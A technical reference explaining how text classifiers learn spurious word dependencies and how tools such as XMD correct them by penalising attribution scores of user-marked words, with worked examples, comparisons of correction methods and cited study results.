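# Correcting a text classifier by marking words it should ignore

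## Text classifiers that rely on the wrong words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "hate" or "not hate" for a social-media post, or "work" or "personal" for an e-mail. Its developers train it on examples rather than writing rules by hand. They gather texts that people have already labelled, called a training set, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. The procedure uses only the texts and labels, not the reasons for the labels, so a word can come to count as evidence for a class merely because it appears often in that class. A classifier has a spurious dependence when it relies on a feature that is associated with a label but is not a reason for it.

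In one remedy, a person sees a ranked list of the words that most influence the classifier and clicks one that should not matter. Software then retrains the classifier so that the word's influence shrinks towards zero in every training text that contains it.

### How a word becomes evidence

Logistic regression on a "bag of words", a very simple classifier, shows how a classifier can come to rely on the wrong words. It ignores word order, keeps one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words present, and turns the sum into a probability *p* that the text is hateful. For each training text, the training procedure changes the weight of every word in it by η(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 for a hateful text and 0 for a harmless one, and η is a small step size. Suppose the name of a religious group occurs in 100 texts, 80 of them hateful, and *p* starts at 0.5 for every text. The name's weight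 then receives 80 increases of 0.5η and 20 decreases of 0.5η, a net gain of 30η. An insult that appears beside the name in those 80 hateful texts receives the same 80 increases, because the update doesn't depend on which word makes a text hateful.

Neural networks such as BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on general text and developers fine-tune for particular tasks, spread the same error signal over many layers. They can take context into account but often fail to. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of which annotators had labelled as hate. They collected 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "homosexual" and "black", from the words that a logistic regression weighted most heavily. Their BERT classifier labelled a New York Times sentence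 about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate. Data collection contributes to the problem because hate speech is rare, so researchers search for it by keyword or sample from sites where it is common.

A classifier can also predict the right label partly because of the wrong word. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) give an example in their paper on *XMD*, an open-source tool for correcting text classifiers. A post calls Muslims terrorists and demands their deportation. The classifier correctly predicts "hate", but it relies on the word "muslims" to do so.

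The other standard case is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 posts on 20 topics. The texts include headers, signatures and quotations from other posts by default, as scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* notes. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) points out that some punctuation marks are more frequent in one topic simply because of how its contributors wrote, and classifiers use those marks as clues to the topic. Headers are more misleading still. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports that in a subset with two topics, Christianity and atheism, the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of prolific posters.

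### Why accuracy can hide the fault

Developers usually test a classifier on texts they held back from training. Its accuracy on those texts is called in-distribution accuracy when they come from the same source as the training set. This measure cannot reveal a dependence on "Posting", because the held-back posts have the same headers and the word still predicts the right answer. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* warns that many classifiers get very high scores on the collection that would not carry over to other documents.

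Out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on texts from a different source, is more likely to reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong words. Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity and used them to compare two versions of a support vector machine classifier. The version trained on the original newsgroup posts scored 94.0% on held-back posts but 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. The other version, trained after someone had manually removed many of the words that do not generalise, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have favoured the version that did worse on the web pages.

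To test whether hate speech classifiers rely too heavily on group names, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 identity terms and assumed that, quotations aside, none contained hate speech. BERT classified 77.8% of them correctly on average over ten runs, so it flagged more than a fifth as hate speech. BERT classifiers trained on posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront got 92.3% right, though on a smaller set of articles that covered only ten of the terms. The error rate evidently varies with the training data and the words tested.

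A lower score on new texts doesn't prove that a classifier relied on the wrong words. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) compared classifiers of positive and negative opinion across film, product and hotel reviews and Twitter posts. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, did better than BERT on the kind of text it was trained on but lost more on the tweets. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, fell by 0.271, compared with 0.240 for BERT. Spurious words may explain part of that drop, but tweets are also short, informal and noisy. The researchers had hoped to predict such drops from shifts in which words the classifier used, but they found no meaningful correlation. A classifier can also rely on the wrong words without losing accuracy on new texts, if those words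 happen to go with the same labels there. Finding the word responsible requires examining individual predictions.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score is an explanation method's estimate of how much one word in a text contributed to the prediction. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) defines an explanation for a text of *L* words *x*₁, …, *x*_L as a sequence of real numbers *a*₁, …, *a*_L, one for each word. In the methods below, a positive score usually means that the word counted towards the label in question, and a negative score that it counted against it.

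For a simple model, we can calculate each word's score exactly instead of estimating it. In the logistic regression above, a word's score is its weight times the number of times it occurs. We can also calculate exact scores for Naive Bayes, which multiplies together how likely each word is under each label.

Where a model is too tangled to read, one can perturb the input and watch the output. The crudest version blanks out a word and records how far the prediction moves. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is more careful:

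1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. It runs the classifier *f* on every copy *z*.
3. It gives each copy a weight π(*z*) that falls off as the copy grows less similar to the original.
4. It fits a small linear model *g*, limited to *K* words, that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 .$$

The coefficients of *g* are the attribution scores. LIME works with any kind of classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. In a test on decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, which were simple enough that the truly important words were known, LIME recovered over 90% of those words. However, a linear model may poorly approximate a deep network, even for texts very similar to the one being explained.

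Gradient methods open the network up. A neural classifier first converts each word into a list of numbers, a vector *e*ᵢ, and calculus gives the rate at which the output *f* changes as that vector changes. Input times gradient multiplies the two and sums over the vector's entries:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

This is cheap, and it can go badly wrong where the output has levelled off. Take a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At input 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1. Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline *e*′, such as a blank text, to the actual input:

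$$a_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e-e')\bigr)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example the average slope is 0.5 over a distance of 2, and the score comes out at 1, as it should.

None of these numbers directly measures what the network does. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) stress in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter gradient scores while the prediction stays the same. This matters even more for a correction that trains on the scores, because training can lower an unreliable score without removing the network's dependence on the word.

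### From one prediction to the whole model

The scores described so far each explain one prediction. Finding out whether a classifier's predictions follow a general pattern requires an explanation of the whole model, which people usually get by aggregating scores across texts. Lee and colleagues average a word's score over all the training texts that contain it and rank the words by that average. The person using XMD clicks on words in this ranked list. Ribeiro and colleagues instead add up a word's absolute scores over all texts and take the square root of the sum.

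The choice between averaging and summing affects which words rank highest. Averaging ranks a word that scores 0.9 in ten texts above a word that scores 0.5 in a thousand. The summing rule reverses that order, giving the rare word about 3 and the common one about 22. Averaging can also give a low rank to a word that pushes strongly towards "hate" in some texts and strongly away from it in others, because the scores cancel out.

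A whole-model explanation can also show groups of words instead of single words. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) drew a word cloud for each of the 30 internal features of a small neural network and let people switch off the features that looked irrelevant. In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni judge that this worked better on glaring faults, such as gender bias in abuse detection, than on subtle ones. Explanations of single predictions show more detail, but someone has to read them one text at a time. Most of the studies in the survey use them anyway.

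### Explain, collect feedback, update

The survey describes all this work as following the same loop, in which the system explains the classifier, a person responds to the explanation, and the system updates the classifier, once or over several rounds. The system can update the classifier by changing its weights directly, changing the training data (for instance by deleting a word from it), or changing the training procedure, as XMD does by adding a penalty on the scores of the words a person has marked.

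The person who marks the words may be the developer, who knows how the model works but perhaps not the subject. For a classifier of medical records, the developers would do better to ask doctors. End users can do it once the system is in use, for example when an e-mail program suggests a folder, shows the words behind the suggestion and accepts a correction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think developers and domain experts are the safer choice, because seeing the reasons for a faulty model's predictions lowers users' trust in it. They concede that fixing some faults requires the end user's knowledge.

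Early work on the idea dealt with e-mail. From 2009, researchers showed users why a Naive Bayes classifier had sorted a message into a particular folder and let them correct it. By 2015 this work had led to EluciDebug, which let users adjust the importance of individual words. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) credits this line of work with the first framework to build explanations into interactive training. In 2016, LIME removed the need for a transparent model, and its inventors had crowd workers pick words to delete from the training data. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues penalised the scores of group names inside BERT. XMD, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023, combined these pieces in one tool with a display, click-based feedback and retraining.

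### Classifiers that can take such a correction today

A penalty on attribution scores requires access to the model's internals and control over its training. Someone who classifies text by prompting a commercial language model has neither, so they can't use this method. It can still be applied to many fine-tuned models, and recent work on those still centres on BERT and related models.

Ghitu and colleagues planted a misleading signal in film reviews and marked it as irrelevant. Ordinary training gave 50.0% average accuracy and 0.1% on the worst-scoring group of test texts. Penalising the gradients of the marked inputs raised these to 71.4% and 64.7%. A version that also keeps the gradients small when the marked inputs shift slightly reached 86.8% and 83.0%. Worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs for both methods, with standard deviations of about 20 and 12 points respectively.

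Harkare and colleagues apply a similar penalty to RoBERTa without human input. Their program flags roughly the top quarter of word scores in each text and lowers them. On the tweets, this left an F1 gap of 0.244, compared with 0.261 when the program picked words at random. On the review sites, the choice of words made little difference. A rule that flags the highest scores will presumably also flag words that really do express opinion, which a person reading the list would leave alone.

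There is less evidence on generative language models, the family that includes today's chatbots. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained classifiers to direct their attention, an internal weighting of the words, to words that people had highlighted as reasons. Two of the four models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were generative, and both are small compared with current systems. Average performance over three runs improved in 7 of 14 tasks for Pythia and 6 for GPT-Neo, similar to the results for BERT (6) and its updated version ModernBERT (8). The improvements were far more consistent for BERT than for the other three models. The highlights were also reasons specific to particular texts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about marking a word to be ignored everywhere.

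Developers of larger models have tried other methods. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral on training texts with written explanations added. This worked better than fine-tuning without explanations, but adding random tokens also helped, though less, so part of the gain did not come from the reasons given. The method also has no obvious way to mark a particular word to be ignored. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) uses internal units that stand for concepts to make emotion, topic and toxicity classifiers, as well as a Qwen language model, inspectable. Other language models name those concepts after training, so a person checking such a classifier would judge a machine-written name for a group of patterns instead of a word from the text.

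## How one click changes the training on every text with the word

To use XMD, a person supplies a trained classifier and the labelled texts used to train it. Clicking on a word changes a target for that word's attribution score. The classifier itself doesn't change until the user has finished clicking and retraining begins, though Lee and colleagues describe the update as happening in real time.

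A user can correct a classifier in XMD by marking a word in every training text that contains it (a word-wide mark) or in one text only (a single-text mark).

### From training texts to a ranked list

XMD first runs the classifier on every training text and computes an attribution score for each word, using gradient methods such as the integrated gradients described above. The score measures how much the word contributed to the label the classifier predicted for that text. A high score for "muslims" therefore means that the word counted towards "hate" in a post the classifier labelled hateful, and towards "not hate" in a post it labelled harmless.

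The tool then ranks the words by their average scores, as mentioned earlier. If *D*_w is the set of training texts that contain the word *w*, and *a*_w(*x*) is the word's score in text *x*, the average is

$$\bar a_w = \frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{x \in D_w} a_w(x).$$

A panel on the left of the screen lists the words from highest average to lowest. In Lee and colleagues' example, the list begins with "muslims", "terrorists", "black", "slave" and "criminals". The ranking measures only influence, so the user has to decide which of these words are legitimate evidence of hate.

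Positive and negative scores can cancel out in this average even if "muslims" always pushes the classifier towards "hate". An explanation method that produces negative scores gives the word a negative score in posts the classifier calls harmless, because the word counted against that label.

Clicking a word shows the training texts that contain it, each with its true label and the classifier's prediction. One text for "muslims" points out that Muslims and terrorists are very different, but the classifier wrongly labels it as hate. The user can then choose "remove" or "add", or cancel the choice with "reset". Removed words turn red in the list, and added words turn green.

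XMD takes the words that a user can click on from the classifier that the user wants to correct. Earlier work on penalising attribution scores had no such list. Kennedy and colleagues took their identity terms from a separate model. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised the scores of a prepared list of identity terms in a classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. Lee and colleagues argue that a classifier corrected from a list made in advance may keep biases that nobody thought to list.

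### What "remove" does to the target scores

Every word in every training text has a target score, which is the attribution score it should have after retraining. Clicking "Remove" sets the word's target to 0 wherever it occurs. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two short texts that the classifier classifies as hate. "Muslims" scores 0.75 in a text that calls Muslims terrorists and 0.87 in one that denies it. After one click, the target is 0 in both texts, although one is labeled "hate" and the other "not hate".

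Words the user has not marked keep their current scores as targets. In the first text, "terrorists" has a score and a target of 0.93. Liu and Avci use the same rule. If the *i*th word of a text has score *a*ᵢ and target *t*ᵢ, then *t*ᵢ is a fixed number for every marked word (0 for a removal) and equals *a*ᵢ for every other word.

Lee and colleagues show the copied scores but do not specify whether the software recalculates the targets for unmarked words during retraining or stores them once beforehand. If it recalculates each target along with the score, the two are always equal and the penalty has no effect on unmarked words. If it stores the targets, the penalty discourages any change in those words' scores. Fixed targets would help by making it harder for the classifier to replace "Spielberg" with "Steven" in film reviews, but they would also make it harder for the classifier to rely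 more on "moving" or "dull".

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing such penalties that Lee and colleagues cite for their training method, uses another convention. It usually gives important words a target of 1 and all others 0, but reverses this when the listed words are unimportant ones. Under the reversed version, removing "muslims" would train the classifier to treat every other word in the text as important, including "are". XMD does not do this, as the targets in its illustrations show.

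### Retraining on two losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its developers want, and training reduces it. XMD adds two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{ER}}.$$

The task loss, *L*_task, is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For each text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The explanation loss, *L*_ER, measures the distance between the attribution scores and their targets. ER stands for explanation regularization, the name for training with such an added penalty.

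XMD offers two ways to measure the distance. For a text of *n* words, Joshi and colleagues define them as

$$\text{squared error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-t_i)^2, \qquad \text{absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-t_i| .$$

They also test four other distances, but three of them could not remove a word on their own. Their versions of cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence multiply each word's term by its target, so a word with a target of 0 adds nothing to the loss. Their order loss requires important words to outscore unimportant ones, but it adds up terms only for the important words, so it is also zero if the user has marked nothing as important. The fourth, Huber loss, would work, but with their settings and scores between 0 and 1 it equals half the squared error.

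The two losses often conflict. With integrated gradients, the scores in a text add up to the difference between the classifier's output for that text and its output for the neutral baseline. If the score of "Spielberg" falls from 0.6 to 0, either the output falls by 0.6 or the other words' scores rise by 0.6 in total. When the review is positive, raising the other scores gives a lower task loss than letting the output fall. Ideally the increase goes to words that express an opinion, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

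Retraining with the penalty is slow because a gradient score is already a derivative, so adjusting the model to change the score requires differentiating again. The software also has to recompute the scores as the model changes. Liu and Avci's small network took 1 minute to train on the task loss alone and 30 minutes with the penalty, using 50 steps to approximate the integral in each score. With 10 steps, training took 6 minutes. Input times gradient, Joshi and colleagues' example of a gradient method, needs only one backward calculation through the network per text.

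Lee and colleagues do not say whether retraining starts from scratch or continues from the existing classifier. Liu and Avci tried both, and starting from scratch worked better. On all the test comments, a network trained with the penalty from the start had an F1 score of 0.752, while a finished classifier trained further with the penalty scored 0.720. Ordinary training scored 0.728. Continuing from a finished classifier would still make sense for a large model that took a long time to train.

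### One click on "Spielberg"

Suppose three film reviews in a training set contain the word "Spielberg", with attribution scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The word's place in the list depends on its average score, (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4. The user clicks the word, reads the three reviews and decides that a director's name is not a reason to call a review positive. The user then chooses "remove", which sets all three targets to 0.

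Averaged over the three occurrences, the squared penalty is

$$\frac{(0.6-0)^2+(0.5-0)^2+(0.1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.62}{3} \approx 0.21,$$

and the absolute penalty is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4. The squared penalty puts most of the pressure on the high scores. Its slope is proportional to the score, so it pushes six times as hard on the 0.6 as on the 0.1, and the push fades as a score approaches 0. The absolute penalty pushes equally hard on all three scores and does not weaken until they reach 0.

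A single-text mark on the first review would set only one target to 0. The penalty would be 0.36 if squared or 0.6 if absolute, and the other reviews' scores of 0.5 and 0.1 would not add to it. Those scores might still fall, because the classifier uses the same internal numbers for every text. But the classifier could also reduce the penalty by treating the first review as an exception.

There is some evidence that a word-wide penalty can also work as intended on new texts. In Liu and Avci's test comments, the average score of "gay" was 0.272 after ordinary training and 0.000 after training with the penalty. The classifier's estimated probability that "I am gay" is toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, close to the 0.144 it gave to "I am straight". The word also lost its association with abuse inside the network. Before the correction, the words with the most similar vectors to "gay" were nearly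 all insults. Afterwards they included "tweaking", "heartening" and "desire", though also "ridiculous".

### How heavily to weigh the penalty

The loss that Lee and colleagues print simply adds the two parts, while Joshi and colleagues multiply the explanation loss by a weight λ:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{ER}}.$$

The value of λ can decide whether the correction happens at all. Suppose the current classifier gives the correct label of each "Spielberg" review a probability of 0.9, so its average task loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Another version would reduce all three "Spielberg" scores to 0.1 but give the correct labels a probability of only 0.8. Its task loss would be about 0.223 and its squared penalty 0.01.

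| Weight λ | Total loss, current classifier | Total loss, changed classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.233 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.224 |

The changed classifier has the lower total when the weight is above about 0.6, so training moves towards it at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.1, the current classifier has the lower total and the dependence on "Spielberg" stays.

These figures average the penalty over the marked occurrences only. The formulas from Joshi and colleagues divide it by the total number of words in the text. If each review has 20 words and the unmarked ones match their targets, the penalty shrinks to a twentieth, and the weight needed for it to prevail rises from about 0.6 to about 12. Without a larger weight, one marked word in a long review could have too little effect to matter.

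Published weights vary enormously and depend on how the scores are measured. Liu and Avci tried values from 1 to 100 million and settled on 1 million for identity terms. Kennedy and colleagues used 0.1 and 1.0. They add up the squared scores φ(*w*) of the listed words in a text without dividing by its length:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2,$$

where *S* is the list of group names and α is the weight. Their score comes from a method called sampling and occlusion. It replaces the words around *w* with plausible alternatives from a language model, measures how much the output changes when it masks *w*, and averages the result over many replacements.

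Raising α from 0.1 to 1.0 increased accuracy on the New York Times articles from 83.2% to 90.1%, with fewer false alarms. But the F1 score on Gab posts fell from 69.5% to 66.7%, slightly below ordinary BERT's 67.9%. F1 scores varied between runs by one to three percentage points, so the difference from ordinary BERT could be due to chance. Anyone using the penalty still has to decide how many missed posts to accept for fewer false alarms, because clicking "remove" doesn't determine this.

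The penalty also changed which other words mattered most. In the ranking of words by average score, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while "poisoned" rose 357 and "blamed" rose 294. Kennedy and colleagues interpret this as the classifier learning from the context around group names. But "stayed" and "ought" also entered the top 20, and neither has any obvious connection with hate.

### Why single-text marks require a correct prediction

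When users mark words in single texts, XMD shows them only texts that the classifier has labelled correctly. Lee and colleagues set this limit because users judge the words as reasons for the true label, while the attribution scores are for the predicted label. If the two labels differed, feedback about one would change the scores for the other.

Suppose a review calls a Spielberg film dull. Its true label is "negative", but the classifier predicts "positive". To help correct this, a user marks "dull" as important, which sets the target for the word's score to 1. Since the score measures support for "positive", retraining would teach the classifier to treat "dull" as a reason to call the review positive.

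Removing a word is less risky than adding one, because a score of 0 means the word supports neither label. A removal could still go wrong if the user removed "wonderful" from a mixed review because it is no reason for a negative label. The score refers to the positive label, which "wonderful" does support. XMD applies the limit to both removals and additions.

A word-wide removal needs no such limit, because the user has decided that "muslims" should count for neither label in any text. The target is therefore 0 whether or not the prediction was right. The dependence may do the most harm in texts that the classifier gets wrong. For example, a single-text mark cannot be used on the harmless post about Muslims and terrorists, because the classifier labeled it as hate. Lee and colleagues' experiments also compare removals restricted to correctly or incorrectly classified texts with removals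 from all texts.

Another solution is to measure the scores against a label that doesn't depend on the prediction. Joshi and colleagues use the true label, so a mark on a misclassified text would have the intended meaning. Liu and Avci always measure support for "toxic" in their two-label classifier.

### How "add" differs

"Add" gives a word a target of 1 instead of 0. When the user adds a word from the ranked list, XMD treats it as important only in texts the classifier has labelled correctly, for the same reason as with single-text marks. If the user added "moving" and the classifier had labelled a positive review containing that word as negative, a target of 1 in that review would teach the classifier that "moving" is a reason for the negative label.

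Adding a word also requires a stronger judgement than removing one. To remove "Spielberg", a user only has to know that the name should never count, but adding "moving" trains the classifier to rely on that word in every correctly classified review that contains it, including one that mentions moving house.

The target of 1 may also be unrealistic. Liu and Avci use it to make their classifier rely on a list of toxic words when training data are scarce. Their scores are integrated gradients of a probability, and the baseline is an input to which the classifier gives a probability of about 0.5. The scores in a text therefore add up to at most about 0.5. A toxic word could score 1 only if the other words had a combined score of about −0.5 or less, and two toxic words could both score 1 only if the rest added up to about −1.5 or less. The target is therefore more useful for pushing the scores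 of toxic words up than as a value they should match. A target of 0 avoids this problem because any number of words can score 0 at once.

### Subword pieces, capitals and word endings

Which texts count as containing a marked word can depend on how the model splits text. Lee and colleagues use "word" and "token" interchangeably, but modern language models usually split uncommon words into smaller tokens. "Spielberg" might become "Spiel" and "berg", each with its own vector and score.

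The software would then have to combine the two scores before ranking the word. If the pieces scored 0.4 and 0.2, adding them would give 0.6 and averaging them 0.3. If they scored 0.4 and −0.4, a penalty on their total would be zero even though both pieces still influenced the output. Penalising each piece separately would avoid this, but a rule that matched "berg" everywhere would also affect reviews that mention Goldberg. Lee and colleagues do not explain which approach XMD takes. Liu and Avci's network mostly avoids the problem because it has one vector for each word that occurs at least five times in the training data.

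The published description of XMD also does not specify whether a click on a word applies to forms with different capitals or endings, such as "muslim" and "muslims" or "Spielberg" and "Spielberg's". One figure prints "Muslims" and the screens show "muslims", but this does not establish whether a click on one applies to the other.

A correction can affect forms of the same word differently. In Kennedy and colleagues' ranking, which treats singular and plural as separate words, one slur rose by 5 places after the penalty while its plural fell by 128. Before the correction, the 20 strongest signs of hate included harmless words such as "nitrous". BERT may have split these words into pieces they share with a slur, though the paper gives no explanation. Unless the software's documentation says otherwise, a careful user would mark every form of the word that appears in the list.

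### Other ways to carry out the same mark

When a user marks "Spielberg" as a word to ignore, the software could, instead of adding a penalty, delete the word from the training texts, set its weight to zero, or add copies of the reviews with another word in its place.

| Method | Can "Spielberg" still influence the classifier? | Retraining needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on its scores | Yes, though usually less | Slower retraining with access to the model's internals | Return to the saved classifier, or retrain without the mark |
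| Deletion from all texts | No, if the software also deletes it from new texts | Ordinary retraining | Restore the texts and retrain |
| Zero weight | No | None | Restore the old weight |
| Added copies with the word replaced | Yes, though usually less | Ordinary retraining on more texts | Discard the copies and retrain |

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni noted in 2021 that no study had tested which way of updating a model suits which task or type of model. Studies by Kennedy and colleagues and by Liu and Avci had each compared a penalty with deleting or replacing words, but not with the other methods.

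In **deletion**, the software removes "Spielberg" from the three reviews and retrains the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used this method with crowd workers over three rounds of explanation, deletion and retraining. Deletion works with any classifier because it changes only the training data.

The effect on new reviews depends on the model. A bag-of-words classifier trained without the word "Spielberg" has no weight for it, so the word cannot affect the output. BERT already has a representation of the name from its earlier training on general text. If fine-tuning leaves out the name, it can still affect the output in ways that fine-tuning did not control, and the classifier might treat it like the names of other directors that stayed in the training reviews. To prevent this, the software must also delete the word from new texts, as Kennedy and colleagues did with their group names.

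Deletion discards useful information that the penalty may preserve. A group name can help distinguish an attack on a group from an ordinary insult, even though it is not evidence of hate by itself. Kennedy and colleagues' BERT classifier found 60.1% of the hateful Gab posts after deletion, compared with 66.8% after ordinary training and 69.4% with the penalty at a weight of 1.0. On the New York Times articles, deletion and the penalty performed almost equally well, at 89.8% and 90.1%. The penalty seems to have removed about as many false alarms as deletion while losing less useful information, although the share of hateful posts found varied by four to seven points between runs.

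Liu and Avci obtained a similar result when they replaced every identity term with a single placeholder. The classifier then receives identical sentences for "I am gay" and "I am straight", so it always gives them the same score. But the F1 score on the test comments fell from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752. Replacing "Spielberg" would probably lower F1 less, since a director's name rarely changes whether the words around it are praise or criticism.

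In a linear bag-of-words model, the software can set the weight of "Spielberg" to 0. Such a model gives the name the same score in every review that contains it once, so it could not have produced the example's scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for such reviews. Suppose instead that the weight is 0.4, and that a logistic regression gives a review containing the name once a 60% probability of being positive. Setting the weight to 0 lowers that probability to about 50%. The change immediately affects every review containing the name, old or new.

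In Naive Bayes, the equivalent of a word's weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the word's likelihood in positive reviews divided by its likelihood in negative ones. To neutralise "Spielberg", the software must make the two likelihoods equal, so that the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Setting one of the likelihoods to 0 would make the model rule out that label for every review that mentions Spielberg, because the model multiplies likelihoods together.

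Setting a word's weight to 0 after training leaves the other weights unchanged, which matters more in logistic regression than in Naive Bayes. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so if "moving" and "Spielberg" often occur in the same positive reviews, "moving" ends up with a smaller weight than it would have had alone. Correcting this would require retraining with the weight of "Spielberg" held at 0, which is equivalent to deleting the word. Naive Bayes estimates each word's likelihoods from its own counts, so the rest of the model needs little or no adjustment.

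EluciDebug gave users this kind of direct control through a bar chart of word importance. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that such changes are fast but may not work well on other texts, so they recommend showing the new predictions immediately and letting the user undo the change. They also describe a gentler rule from a 2020 study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, which raised a word's weight by 20% for the label the user said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other label. The rule worked well, but it is unclear why, or whether 20% is the best amount.

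BERT has no single weight for "Spielberg", so this method does not carry over to it. The closest method for neural networks is *FIND*, which switches off internal features, but one feature can respond to many words.

**Added copies.** The last method keeps the original reviews and adds copies that have the same label but replace "Spielberg" with another word. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, Teso and Kersting added training examples this way in 2019 to reduce the effect of misleading words. The copies give the classifier examples of positive reviews without the name.

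The update rule for logistic regression from the beginning of this reference shows how much this helps. Assume that the three reviews are positive, that all contain "moving", and that the classifier starts with a probability of 0.5 for every text. Without copies, "Spielberg" and "moving" each gain 1.5η in the first pass through the data. Adding three copies of each review makes twelve texts. "Moving" occurs in all of them and gains 6η, while "Spielberg" still gains 1.5η. As the weight of "moving" grows, the classifier's errors on the original reviews shrink, so "Spielberg" gains less in later passes.

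The weight of "Spielberg" might not reach 0, because the name still occurs only in positive reviews. The replacement name can also gain weight. If all nine copies use "Smith", that name gains 4.5η in the first pass, three times as much as "Spielberg". Nine different names would gain only 0.5η each. Adding "Spielberg" to three negative reviews would address the problem more directly by cancelling its gain of 1.5η in the first pass, but the added sentences might make little sense.

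Copies also make the training set larger, unlike the penalty, deletion and zero weight. The increase depends on how common the word is. With three copies per text, marking a word that occurs in 5,000 reviews would add 15,000 texts.

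## What a word-wide mark can and cannot express

A user who tells a classifier to ignore "Spielberg" everywhere asks for much more than a user who gives the same instruction for one review. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output for a text *x*, and let *x*∖*w* be the same text without the word *w*. A single-text mark on a text *x*₀ asks for

$$f(x_0) = f(x_0 \setminus w),$$

while a word-wide mark asks for

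$$f(x) = f(x \setminus w) \quad \text{for every } x \in D_w,$$

where *D*_w is again the set of training texts that contain the word. Neither condition covers new texts, so both marks depend on the classifier treating new texts like the old ones. XMD doesn't impose these conditions directly either. It pushes the word's attribution score towards 0 and relies on the score to reflect the word's influence.

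In a linear bag-of-words model, marking a word to be ignored in one text has the same effect as marking it to be ignored in every text. Deleting a word changes the model's sum by the word's weight times its count, so a word that appears in a text has no influence there only if its weight is 0, which means it has no influence on any text. The two marks differ only for models such as BERT, where a word's influence can vary with the words around it.

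### One click instead of 400

If "Spielberg" occurs in 400 reviews, one word-wide click replaces 400 single-text marks. Lee and colleagues timed two graduate students marking words in XMD one text at a time, and they took about 60 seconds per text. At that pace, 400 reviews would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, although the students could mark several words in each text in that time.

A word-wide mark also influences training more than a single-text mark does. Suppose "Spielberg" scores 0.5 once in each of those 400 reviews, and the software averages the squared penalties over all 10,000 reviews in the training set. The word-wide mark then adds 400 × 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.01 to the loss, while a single-text mark adds 0.000025. With the same penalty weight λ, training could easily fail to enforce the single-text mark.

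Marking a rare word saves little effort. *Learning with feature feedback* (Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017) gives the example of "filibuster", which strongly suggests that a document is about politics but appears in few documents. When a user highlights such a word as relevant, one of the paper's methods also credits the word's topics, so the feedback affects documents that don't contain it. Spreading an instruction to ignore a word would be riskier, because a topic that includes "Spielberg" might also include "masterpiece", which the classifier may need.

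A word-wide mark covers many texts at once but is less precise than a mark on a single text. Joshi and colleagues note in *ER-TEST* that instructions drawn from a word list are less fine-grained than reasons marked text by text, though they may teach the classifier something more general. Word-wide marks have four main limits. Single-text marks largely avoid one of these, the problem of context, but share the other three.

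### Words whose effect depends on context

Suppose a training set has 100 negative hotel reviews that say "problems" and 100 positive ones that say "no problems". If the classifier ignores "no", all 200 reviews become the same text. It has to give them all the same label, so it gets at most half of them right. Its task loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 0.5, and is then ln 2, or about 0.69, per review. A classifier that uses "no" can bring the loss close to 0. Adjusting λ does not solve this problem, because the classifier keeps using "no" if the weight is small and loses accuracy if it is large.

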